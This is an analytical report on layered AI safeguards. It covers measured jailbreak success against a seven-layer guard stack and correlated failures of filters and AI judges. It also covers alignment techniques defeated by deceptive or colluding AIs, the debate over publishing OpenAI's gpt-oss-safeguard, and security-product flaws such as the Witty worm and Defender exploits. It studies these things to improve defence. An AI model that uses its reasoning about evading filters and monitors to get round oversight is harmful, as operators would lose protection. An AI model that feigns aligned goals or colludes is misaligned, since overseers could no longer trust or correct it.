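
The three comparisons gave correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, this means two runs both succeed on about 67% of the requests, compared with 55% if the runs were independent. These runs used no safeguards, so the correlation between two safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds 0.620.

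No pair clearly exceeded the control. The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646, which would look like a serious shared weakness without the control. Five pairs were above 0.620. The highest was the pair of probes, which exceeded 0.620 by 0.026, while the three control figures differed by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was about 0.34 wide.

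The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard could still be failing on the same requests as the other layers, because a correlation can't get very high when one layer almost never fails. If one layer fails on 3% of requests, another fails on 72%, and every request that gets past the first also gets past the second, the correlation is only 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.110, so nearly everything that got past the guard probably got past the filter too.

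Most of the correlations between safeguards were near 0.6, whereas independent safeguards would have correlations near zero. The comparison with the control found no evidence that the overlap came from anything the two safeguards had in common, but the intervals were so wide that it could have missed a moderate shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured agreement among the six layers other than the guard as a group and got 0.58, on a measure that is zero for independent layers.

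### How much is just difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee had shown that unequal difficulty alone makes independently built programs fail together. To estimate how much of the overlap it explained here, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model in which the chance *P* that an attack succeeds depends on two numbers:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here α is higher for a weaker safeguard *d*, and *u* is higher for a request *i* that is easier to get answered. Each request has the same *u* for every safeguard. In the model, safeguards fail independently on any given request, so any correlation it predicts comes from request difficulty alone.

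It predicted an average correlation of 0.487 for the 15 pairs without the guard. The observed average was 0.585, so difficulty accounted for about 83% of the observed correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a simpler method, which compares only requests that succeeded equally often against the unprotected model. This lowered the average by 71%, to 0.171.

The simpler method is easier to trust in one respect, because it uses only unprotected runs. The model above learns *u* partly from the safeguards' own failures, and Jo and colleagues warned that a difficulty estimate can hide a shared flaw if it comes from the same systems that have the flaw. But three runs are a crude measure of difficulty, so part of the remaining 0.171 may also be due to difficulty.

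These percentages vary with the attack and the protected model. With the second attack, the simpler method removed 48% of the correlation, and with Llama 2 as the protected model, it removed 34%.

### The same prompt through every layer

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the 800 final prompts from one round of searches to every layer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the model's own answers. Their correlation of exactly 1 is therefore not evidence of a shared weakness. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

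This depends heavily on the thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the filters and probes to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter setting would have blocked more. They recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison, because an operator can't learn anything about the designs of two layers from their correlation if neither layer has any effect.

A layer can also block many prompts while adding almost no protection. With Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, a 64% block rate that a seller could truthfully advertise. But Llama 2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway, so the outcomes were almost the same as with no probe.

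### Attacking the whole stack

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven layers together, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. With so few successes, they couldn't tell whether the other six layers had added anything, so they removed the guard and attacked those six.

| Stack | Expected from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
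| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

The six layers together outperformed the best single layer by about seven percentage points. But an operator who had tested each layer separately would have expected more than twice that improvement. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair outperformed its stronger layer.

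The paper attributes the gap between expected and measured success to interactions between layers, but at least some of it may come from random variation between runs. The expected figure counts only requests that got past every layer in separate runs, and a request can fail in one of them by chance. For the two probes, separate tests suggested that 67% of requests would beat both, and the measured figure was 75%. Two runs against the unprotected model also both succeed 67% of the time, although each succeeds 74% of the time. The gap for the probes is therefore about what two layers that did nothing would produce. Whatever the cause, the calculation makes a stack look safer than it is.

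### The cost in false refusals

A stack refuses a prompt if any layer causes a refusal, so each added layer can add false refusals. If the seven layers had refused harmless prompts independently, at the rates in the first table, the stack would have refused 81% of them. It refused only 60%, because the layers' refusals overlapped a good deal. This overlap is helpful, since a layer that refuses the same harmless prompts as another adds fewer false refusals than one that refuses very different prompts.

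The assembled stack refused 83% of the prompts, including every prompt that at least one layer had refused alone and 23 that no layer had. Luck in a search can't explain this gap, because the test involved no search and all three rounds gave the same result. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the two layers that change how the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more hesitant, and the aggregator then takes a majority vote among the hesitant answers. Together they produce refusals that neither would cause alone.

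On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to provoke false refusals, the stack refused 398. The guard model alone refused 35% of that set and 26% of the first one. Going from one layer to seven reduced the first attack's success rate from 3.0% to 2.3%, which could be chance, and raised false refusals on the first set from 26% to 83%, which is too high for a commercial service. But Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the layers to cover different types of safeguard, and an operator who picked and tuned layers to work together could presumably do much better.

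### How far the results carry

Both protected models are small and date from 2023. The study tested single prompts, not long conversations or agents, and used one set of layers in one order. Each attack was a single automated search, whereas a real attacker could switch between methods.

The repeat with Llama 2 mostly showed the limits of this kind of measurement. The first attack succeeded against the unprotected Llama 2 only about 15% of the time, which left few successes to compare. After two runs the control was at 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which looked like confirmation. A third run lowered the control's average to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not learn anything from false refusals either, because Llama 2 refused half of the harmless prompts by itself and the full stack refused all of them. The method needs safeguards that fail fairly often,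 which are not the ones operators most want to know about.

The grader also added noise, changing its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same text twice. It declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, apparently because of its own safety training, and a second grader rated 167 of those harmful. One author then read 618 answers, most of them hard cases, and rated 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher. With the human labels, the control fell to 0.594, and no pair without the guard exceeded it. Pairs with the guard were already far below.

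The first version of the study shows the risk of relying on a single run. Alotaibi and colleagues had run the attack once, without the control, and reported positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for all 15 pairs they could measure. They also found no successful attack on the six layers without the guard, although the prediction from separate tests was 19%. In the revision, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, and the prediction was too low instead of too high. One likely reason is that they had first set the thresholds on the same harmless prompts they later used for testing. This made the token-anomaly filter look far stronger than it was. The attack succeeded against it 35% of the time, but 64% once they set the threshold on other text.

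### Fixed rules and AI judges

The token-anomaly filter was the only layer that didn't depend on a neural network, and it blocked almost nothing, so the study couldn't show whether a simpler kind of check fails on different inputs than neural networks do. Yang (2026) made that comparison for agents in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 proposed actions such as running a command or changing a database. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were general-purpose AI models that judged each action.

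Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. A DeepSeek model's failures overlapped with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about as much as the failures of Anthropic's models overlapped with each other.

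This supports the idea that an operator gains more by adding a fixed rule than by adding another AI judge. Still, Yang didn't conclude that the rules and judges were independent, because failing to find a link is weak evidence when the data could easily have missed one. The same caution applies to the seven-layer study. Before running the test for independence, Yang set a standard based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means no link, and the data had to show that the ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with ratios from 0.31 to 10.

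The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they hadn't been written for. Adding rules for cloud systems cut their overall misses by a fifth, but any three of the AI judges would already have stopped every newly caught action. Nobody was trying to beat the rules in these measurements, but an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

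### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Similar questions arise about alignment techniques, which developers use to make the model itself behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven of these techniques by argument instead of experiment.

For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions could defeat it. Examples are an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals from early in training, several AI systems that collude, and a sudden jump in capability. The same five conditions could defeat three inexpensive techniques: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text, so they inherit whatever went wrong at that stage.

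Dung and Mai found more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity and doesn't depend on rival AIs staying honest, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Both would fail if the model learned good behaviour in training and then behaved differently in new situations. It is not yet known whether developers can combine the two in practice.

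Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of its ratings are shaky. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to learn, as safe from deception and collusion, but their discussion warns of both. Listing shared conditions also doesn't establish how often they occur, or how likely each technique is to fail when they do. Dung and Mai see promise in iterated amplification and in a proposed AI that answers questions without pursuing goals, since both have few weaknesses in the table, but they expect both to be expensive for developers.

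## OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard and the dispute over open filters

A guard model was the most effective layer against the first attack on Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. Many guard models are free to download, and experts disagree about whether developers should publish them. The dispute intensified in October 2025, when OpenAI published two guard models that work much like a filter it uses itself.

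### A filter that reads the operator's rules

OpenAI called the models gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Anyone may download, modify and sell them under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). According to the model card on Hugging Face, the larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip.

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy those people followed, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new examples and train it again. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, so a company only has to edit the policy to change its rules. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

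OpenAI had developed this approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In some product launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant text and has Safety Reasoner check only that.

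In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST, a nonprofit that worked on the release, described the published model as a core component of OpenAI's own safeguards. OpenAI was more careful and called it an open version of the same approach. The open models are clearly different from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model had to apply several policies to a text and get every one right. Safety Reasoner did this for 52.2% of texts, the larger open model for 46.3% and the smaller one for 43.6%. Because the models are related but different, a weakness that an attacker finds in an open model may or may not exist in Safety Reasoner.

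### What ROOST has built

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which praised gpt-oss-safeguard, has received funding from OpenAI. It started in February 2025 with $27 million from backers that also included Google, Discord and Roblox, according to Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*.

ROOST's two main products, Osprey and Coop, are moderation tools rather than guard models. Osprey, which Discord donated, lets a platform write rules that detect abuse and helps staff investigate it. According to ROOST, it processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky. Coop, which ROOST acquired from Cove, sends flagged content to human reviewers and can report child abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such reports. ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, published in June 2026, reports that an adopter with tens of millions of users expects to cut its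 yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST is also working to link the two products so that reviewers' decisions in Coop can improve detection in Osprey.

Developers share guard models and advice through the ROOST Model Community. By the second half of 2026, it included gpt-oss-safeguard, Mistral's Shieldstral and models from Roblox, Musubi, Zentropi and the research institute Mila. ROOST's roadmap for that period also includes Pigeon, a translation layer that would let operators plug in any of these models through a common format, though the approach had not yet been agreed. Pigeon should make it easier to replace a bad guard model, but every operator who used it would be exposed to the same flaws in Pigeon.

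ROOST's founding president, Camille François, acknowledged in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, still didn't exist. In November 2026 ROOST announced a study of how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material.

### The case against publishing

David Krueger, a professor at Mila who works on AI safety, told Fortune a week after the release that publishing the models could help both attackers and defenders. He expected these classifiers and similar safeguards to become easier to get around (Nolan, *OpenAI's new safety tools*, 2025).

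The owner of a hosted filter can record an attacker's tests, slow them down or close the account, but nobody else sees the tests an attacker runs on a downloaded copy. What the attacker learns could be useful against every service that runs the same filter. Nolan reports that researchers have shown that evasions found on one open model sometimes work on other models, including closed ones.

OpenAI's own tests suggest another possible weakness. OpenAI checked whether the model followed the operator's instructions or the user's message when the two conflicted in an ordinary chat. On one of these tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it was built from. The smaller one passed 51.2% of the time, down from 63.9%. OpenAI argues that this matters less for a guard model, because users aren't supposed to talk to it directly. But the text it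 judges often comes from users. In the *SafePyramid* (2026) tests, for instance, gpt-oss-safeguard received the policy as the developer's message and the conversation as the user's. The chat tests don't measure how well the model classifies such text, so they are only a reason to test that separately.

Publication is also permanent. ROOST counts it as an advantage that the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", though any flaws in it can't be withdrawn either. OpenAI can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies that operators already run, and attackers can practise on the old version for as long as some services still use it.

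### The case for publishing

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He said he and his colleagues had recently come across a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time, without looking for one. He still thinks open filters are worth having because they stop less determined people. That benefit depends on determined attackers keeping their methods private, because once one of them publishes a way past a shared filter, everyone else can copy it.

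Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain, followed by stronger defences as more people studied the filters. Outsiders have been able to study gpt-oss-safeguard, as LatchBio did with its biology requests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that some closed services return a verdict without a probability, which prevents researchers from calculating standard measures of accuracy. An operator can also decide when to update an open model, whereas the owner of a hosted filter may change it without warning.

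Someone still has to repair a flaw after it is found. The licence lets anyone try, but for most operators that would mean retraining a large model and then testing whether the repair has made something else worse, which is much harder than correcting a few lines of code. In practice, they may have to wait for OpenAI to fix the flaw.

François and her colleagues also cite officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, who wrote that security experts generally favour publishing security tools. One of their reasons was that adversaries will often get the tools anyway. That reason makes sense for software that criminals can buy or write themselves, but it is less convincing for a filter whose weights have never left the owner's servers.

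The argument about access seems stronger to me than either of these, because it doesn't depend on who wins the race to find flaws.

Bluesky's team said at ROOST's launch that matching the safety measures of established social media companies takes hundreds of tools and millions of dollars. A small forum that can't afford this may have to choose between a free filter with known weaknesses and no filter at all.

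ROOST's broadest claim is that closed systems concentrate risk. In child safety, for example, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. Two of the five authors, François and Juliet Shen, hold senior positions at ROOST. The group praised OpenAI for publishing detailed test results for a new image classifier in November 2026. Publishing test results helps buyers and reviewers without giving attackers the weights, but outsiders then depend on the company's choice of tests.

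Publishing a filter removes only some of the risk of many services relying on it. If a thousand services rent one closed classifier, a single company can change it, raise its price or have an outage that affects them all. Services that download an open classifier can each run their own copy, which mostly removes these dangers, but the copies have the same weights and so make the same mistakes.

### Does a filter have a key?

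Cryptographers settled a similar dispute long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Another is that its users should be able to change the key easily. With such a cipher, an army whose cipher machine is captured can keep its later messages safe by changing the key.

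By this standard, a filter that works only while its design is secret is a bad filter. But it doesn't follow that publishing a design is harmless. Under the principle, designers should confine all the secrecy to something small and replaceable, and a guard model has no obvious part like that. Its weights determine its verdicts, and OpenAI published them.

In *Open by Design*, Bertucio gives ROOST's answer to people who worry about visible code, which is that ROOST's tools detect, label and route content but don't reveal the signals or decision rules a particular platform uses. This is a good answer for Osprey, because a platform can keep its rules private and rewrite them after an attacker works them out. It is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard, where much of the decision-making is in the published weights.

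To serve as a replaceable key, a filter's policy would have to be easy to change, and changing it would have to make an attacker's earlier work useless. Operators can easily rewrite the policy, but whether that makes the earlier work useless depends on how much the policy affects the filter's verdict.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that in an ideal world openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a standard result about software testing. Testers find the common flaws first, so the remaining ones get rarer, and after *t* hours of testing the program fails at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

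Suppose that closing the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. The testers' *t* hours are then worth only *t*/λ, which leaves more flaws in the program. But an attacker also works λ times more slowly, so the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

For example, suppose *K* is 1 and λ is 5. If the open program has been tested for 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in it. The same amount of testing on the closed program is only as effective as 2,000 hours on the open one. An attacker with the closed program's source code could therefore find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, but without the code the search takes five times as long, or about 10,000 hours.

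The result holds only if a system has many independent flaws, and people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions. He meant the theorem to draw attention to the ways real systems differ, several of which matter for guard models.

One problem is the delay in fixing flaws and installing the fixes. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and he notes that most network attacks used flaws for which patches already existed. To fix an open guard model, the maker has to train a new version and every operator has to install it. Cloudflare and Snowflake still listed Llama Guard 3 after Meta had released version 4.

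A large number of rare flaws also favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Guard models may well resemble this program, since people can express the same request in an enormous number of ways.

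Related flaws can help either attackers or defenders. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about twenty years, and few outsiders had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. With buffer overflows, defenders benefited because they developed tools against the whole class instead of fixing each flaw separately. If many evasions of a guard model have a common cause, retraining might likewise stop many of them at once.

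The theorem also assumes that secrecy slows both sides equally, but OpenAI's staff can test a private filter with full access to its weights, while attackers can only send it inputs from outside. Anderson argued that, for ordinary software, tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outweigh a few dozen insiders. That may no longer hold when AI can do much of the testing, since a company can run many tests without recruiting anyone. Rao warns in *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* that attackers also use AI to reverse-engineer defences. But they still can't test a private filter offline.

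These points suggest that publishing a guard model helps attackers more than publishing ordinary software does, but they don't show how much more. Anderson wanted researchers to compare open and closed versions of the same program. gpt-oss-safeguard and the closed Safety Reasoner are fairly close to such a pair, but only OpenAI can see the attacks on Safety Reasoner.

### What an operator can keep private

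Operators can modify an open filter, most simply by changing its policy. Two experiments from 2026 measured how closely guard models follow the policy they are given.

*LPG* (2026) tested whether models would change their verdict on a rule-breaking text to "safe", as they should, after only the broken rule was deleted from the policy. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and a version that reasoned first did so in 82%. When the whole policy was removed, the models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard therefore needed a policy before it would flag anything, but its verdict often didn't depend on the particular rule.

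*SingGuard* (2026) describes a test with the opposite change, in which the policy banned something that models normally allow. The seven models gave the right verdict between 38% and 57% of the time. When the policy and the models' usual standards both allowed the text, the models were right at least 89% of the time.

Neither experiment tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which may follow policies better, and neither involved an attacker. Still, if a filter often gives the same verdict when its policy changes, an evasion that works under one policy will often work under another. Keeping the policy secret would then not protect the filter as well as a secret key protects encrypted data.

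Many policies won't be secret anyway. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, and shared them through ROOST. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to write precise rules. OpenAI urged developers to adapt the texts and add other safeguards, and said that its own internal policies go further. Developers who copy the rules unchanged will use the same model and policy as everyone else who does so. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, had warned that adopting OpenAI's standards across the industry could entrench one company's view of safety.

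Changing the threshold offers even less protection, since it affects only borderline text.

Fine-tuning, or further training on the operator's own data, comes closer to a secret key because it produces weights that attackers can't download. It may not remove blind spots inherited from the published model. The study by Bommasani and colleagues gives some reason for hope, but it measured ordinary errors, and an evasion designed for the public model might still work on a fine-tuned version that judges many ordinary inputs differently. Fine-tuning also takes data. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator with that much data might do better to train a private filter from the start.

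The best evidence supports adding a different kind of check, such as the fixed rules in Yang's test of agent actions. But nobody was trying to beat those rules, and one of the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack worked well until an attack reworded the requests.

A private change can help even if it isn't as good as a key, because it forces the attacker to try things on the live service, where the operator might notice. Suppose an attacker has a supply of inputs that beat the public filter, and each has a probability *r* of also beating the operator's modified version. After each failure, the operator detects the attacker and closes the account with probability *d*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

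$$\frac{r}{r + d - rd}$$

| Chance that each input also beats the modified filter | Success with no monitoring | Success if the operator catches 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no real change) | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% |
| 5% | 100% | 21% |

In this example, a private change helps little without monitoring, because the attacker can keep trying. The change must also be substantial, or the attacker will rarely fail and monitoring will help little. Even the combination in the last row is weaker if attackers can easily open new accounts, since ten accounts would raise the chance of at least one success from 21% to about 90%.

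Large companies have the resources to do both. Small teams, as Rao points out, may have no engineers available to respond to alerts. They are also the least likely to have data for fine-tuning, so the operators who gain most from a free filter will often run it without modifying it.

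## Antivirus and firewall flaws: the Witty worm and Symantec

If a filter misses a harmful prompt, its operator is usually no worse off than with no filter. But if the filter's own software has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine, the operator would have been safer without it. Makers of firewalls and antivirus programs were dealing with such flaws in their own products long before anyone sold AI guardrails.

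### The Witty worm

A firewall inspects network traffic and blocks anything that looks dangerous. In 2004 several firewall products from the American company Internet Security Systems (ISS) used the same module to analyse traffic. The part of the module that read messages from the chat service ICQ contained buffer overflows, the class of flaw that Forrest and her colleagues had used as their test case. The module treated certain incoming traffic as ICQ traffic without checking, so a computer could be vulnerable even if nobody on it used ICQ.

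The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004. On 18 March eEye and ISS announced it, and ISS released corrected versions. A worm that exploited it began to spread the next evening. Its code contained the phrase "insert witty message here", so people called it Witty.

Shannon and Moore (*The Spread of the Witty Worm*, 2004) tracked the worm with a "network telescope", a block of internet addresses with almost no real computers behind them. The block contains about 1/256 of all addresses, so it receives roughly one in every 256 packets sent by a worm that picks its targets at random.

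Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 computers and reached most of the vulnerable ones within 45 minutes. An infected computer sent out 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and repeated this until it crashed or somebody restarted it. After 12 hours half of the infected computers were inactive, which Shannon and Moore believe was mainly because the worm had crashed them. Witty was the first widespread worm to damage the machines it infected, and the first to attack a security product.

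Witty could infect only computers running ISS software. Their owners had taken more care than most people, but those who hadn't updated within a day lost data because of the security product they had installed. Slammer's victims, by comparison, had had six months to install Microsoft's fix. Witty was also unusually good at getting into private networks, because it could infect the firewalls meant to keep attackers out.

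Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches was unrealistic. They wanted software makers to release software with fewer flaws, and they wanted internet infrastructure that could contain an outbreak without users' help.

### Why 12,000 computers were enough

Slammer had infected between 75,000 and 100,000 computers. Witty had far fewer potential targets, but "it nailed just about all of them", Shannon said in the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004).

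Guessing addresses at random seems a poor way to find 12,000 computers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, since only about one guess in 358,000 hits a vulnerable machine. But at the worm's peak, the average infected computer sent 970 packets a second, enough to hit one about every six minutes. Each new victim then started guessing too. The standard model for this kind of spread is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}\,I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)$$

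where *I* is the number of infected computers, *N* the number that are vulnerable, *r* the number of packets each one sends per second, and 2³² the number of possible addresses. The bracket slows the growth as the worm runs out of new victims.

The telescope recorded 110 computers infected with Witty in the first ten seconds and 160 after half a minute, far too many for random guessing. Whoever released the worm must have started with a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some computers. Starting from 160 infected computers, with *r* at 970, the model reaches 95% of the 12,000 in about 45 minutes. The close match with the observed time is partly luck, because the average speed over the whole outbreak was only 357 packets a second, which would give about two hours.

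In the model, the worm also spreads more slowly when the product it attacks is rarer. With a tenth as many vulnerable computers, and a tenth as many infected at the start, it would need about seven and a half hours, which is ten times as long but still too short for most people to install a patch.

O'Donnell's calculation, in which criminals ignore Macs until enough people own them, assumes that attackers want to make money. Destroying hard disks earns nothing, so a small market share didn't deter an attacker who wanted to destroy them. An operator therefore can't rely on an obscure AI guardrail being too little used to attract attacks, especially if the attack is easy to automate.

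### One engine in all of Symantec's products

In June 2016 Tavis Ormandy, of Google's security research team Project Zero, published flaws in Symantec's antivirus software. Symantec used one scanning engine in its business products and its Norton consumer products, so the flaws affected all of them. A US government alert, US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), counted 24 products. Hackett (2016), in *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities*, counted 25, of which 17 were for companies and eight were Norton products. The difference probably comes from how they counted editions.

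Most of the flaws were in code that unpacks files. Malware authors can compress a program to change how it looks, so a scanner has to undo the compression before it can recognise the malware. It also has to look inside archives, emails and Office documents. Symantec's code mishandled data sizes in such files, which could lead to buffer overflows and similar memory errors.

The scanner checked files as they arrived, so an attacker only had to email someone a file or send them a link. The victim didn't have to open the file. The software was vulnerable in its default settings, and the scanner ran with the highest privileges on the computer. On Windows, some of the unpacking code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can affect everything else. Ormandy called the flaws "as bad as it gets" and warned that attackers could write a worm to exploit them. Such a worm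 would have had far more potential victims than Witty, since millions of people used the affected software, according to Hackett.

Ormandy also found that Symantec's engine used open-source libraries that the company hadn't updated in at least seven years. Dozens of flaws in those libraries were already public, some with working exploits. Symantec's customers therefore shared old weaknesses with everyone else using the same code, much as Log4j users later did.

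Symantec fixed the flaws, and Ormandy thanked its security team for working quickly. Symantec (2016) reported that it had added checks to its development process and knew of no attacks that used the flaws. A week later US-CERT hadn't seen any evidence of attacks either.

Symantec described the danger more mildly than Ormandy did. Its advisory says an attack would typically crash the software but could also let an attacker run code. Ormandy said his exploit for one of the flaws worked every time, so his assessment seems better supported, at least for that flaw.

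All Norton products updated themselves, but many corporate customers had to install the fix by hand. One edition for small businesses with Macs got its update on 13 July, 15 days after Symantec's announcement. By comparison, Witty appeared one day after the announcement of the ISS flaw.

### Why security software is exposed

The ISS and Symantec flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. What made them so dangerous was the job the software does.

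Security software has to read whatever attackers send. To find out whether a strange attachment is harmful, a scanner has to open it, even though a careful person could leave it unopened. Scanners also handle many file formats, including obscure ones that the computer's owner never uses, and each format needs its own code. Closer inspection can expose more code to attack. Under Symantec's default settings, some files triggered extra tests, and one of the flaws Ormandy found was in code that only those tests used.

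The software also needs wide access to the computer. It must be able to read every file to find malware, and to delete files and stop programs to remove it. An attacker who takes over a virus scanner can therefore get the whole machine, whereas taking over a photo viewer may expose only one user's files.

Companies also tend to install the same security product on every computer, including the most important ones. A company that used Symantec's products on both its mail server and its laptops ran the same engine on both, so a single malicious email could attack the server and then the recipient's laptop.

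Ormandy had reported problems similar to Symantec's in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, and Hackett adds McAfee and Trend Micro to the list.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still exploit security products, though most of the recent attacks that companies have confirmed differ from Witty. In April 2026 a researcher who uses the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published exploits for three flaws in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, to protest Microsoft's handling of the reports. Two of them, BlueHammer and RedSun, let someone who can already run programs on a computer take full control of it. The third, UnDefend, can stop Defender from updating.

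The researcher released the exploits on 3 and 15 April. The security company Huntress saw an intruder use BlueHammer from 10 April and the other two on 16 April, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft had patched BlueHammer that week, but not the other two. The security company Vectra pointed out that the exploits work well together, because an intruder can take control with one and then use UnDefend to make Defender gradually worse at catching later attacks.

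In May, Microsoft fixed two more Defender flaws that attackers were using, and CISA (2026) added both to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The Hacker News reported that they appeared to be RedSun and UnDefend, but that Microsoft hadn't confirmed this. Federal agencies had until 3 June to install the fixes or stop using Defender, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026). In July, CISA reported that criminals had used BlueHammer in ransomware attacks, according to SOCRadar's *BlueHammer, RedSun, and UnDefend* (2026).

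The May update also fixed a memory overflow that could let an outsider run code on the computer, the same class of flaw as Symantec's in 2016. There was no sign that anyone had used it.

In August, Microsoft was working on a fix for another Defender flaw with a public exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw*). In September, Nightmare Eclipse published a Defender exploit that worked on fully patched Windows machines (Arghire, 2026, *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*). The same researcher had just released exploits for CrowdStrike and Avast products, so switching to either company's products wouldn't have avoided the problem (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*).

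Trend Micro's Apex One has a different weak point, the central server that manages the small program installed on each of a company's computers. In August 2025, attackers were exploiting a flaw in the server's management console before Trend Micro had a patch. An attacker who could reach the console over the network could run commands on it without logging in, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54987, CVE-2025-54948* (2025). By then, CISA's list contained nine Apex One flaws.

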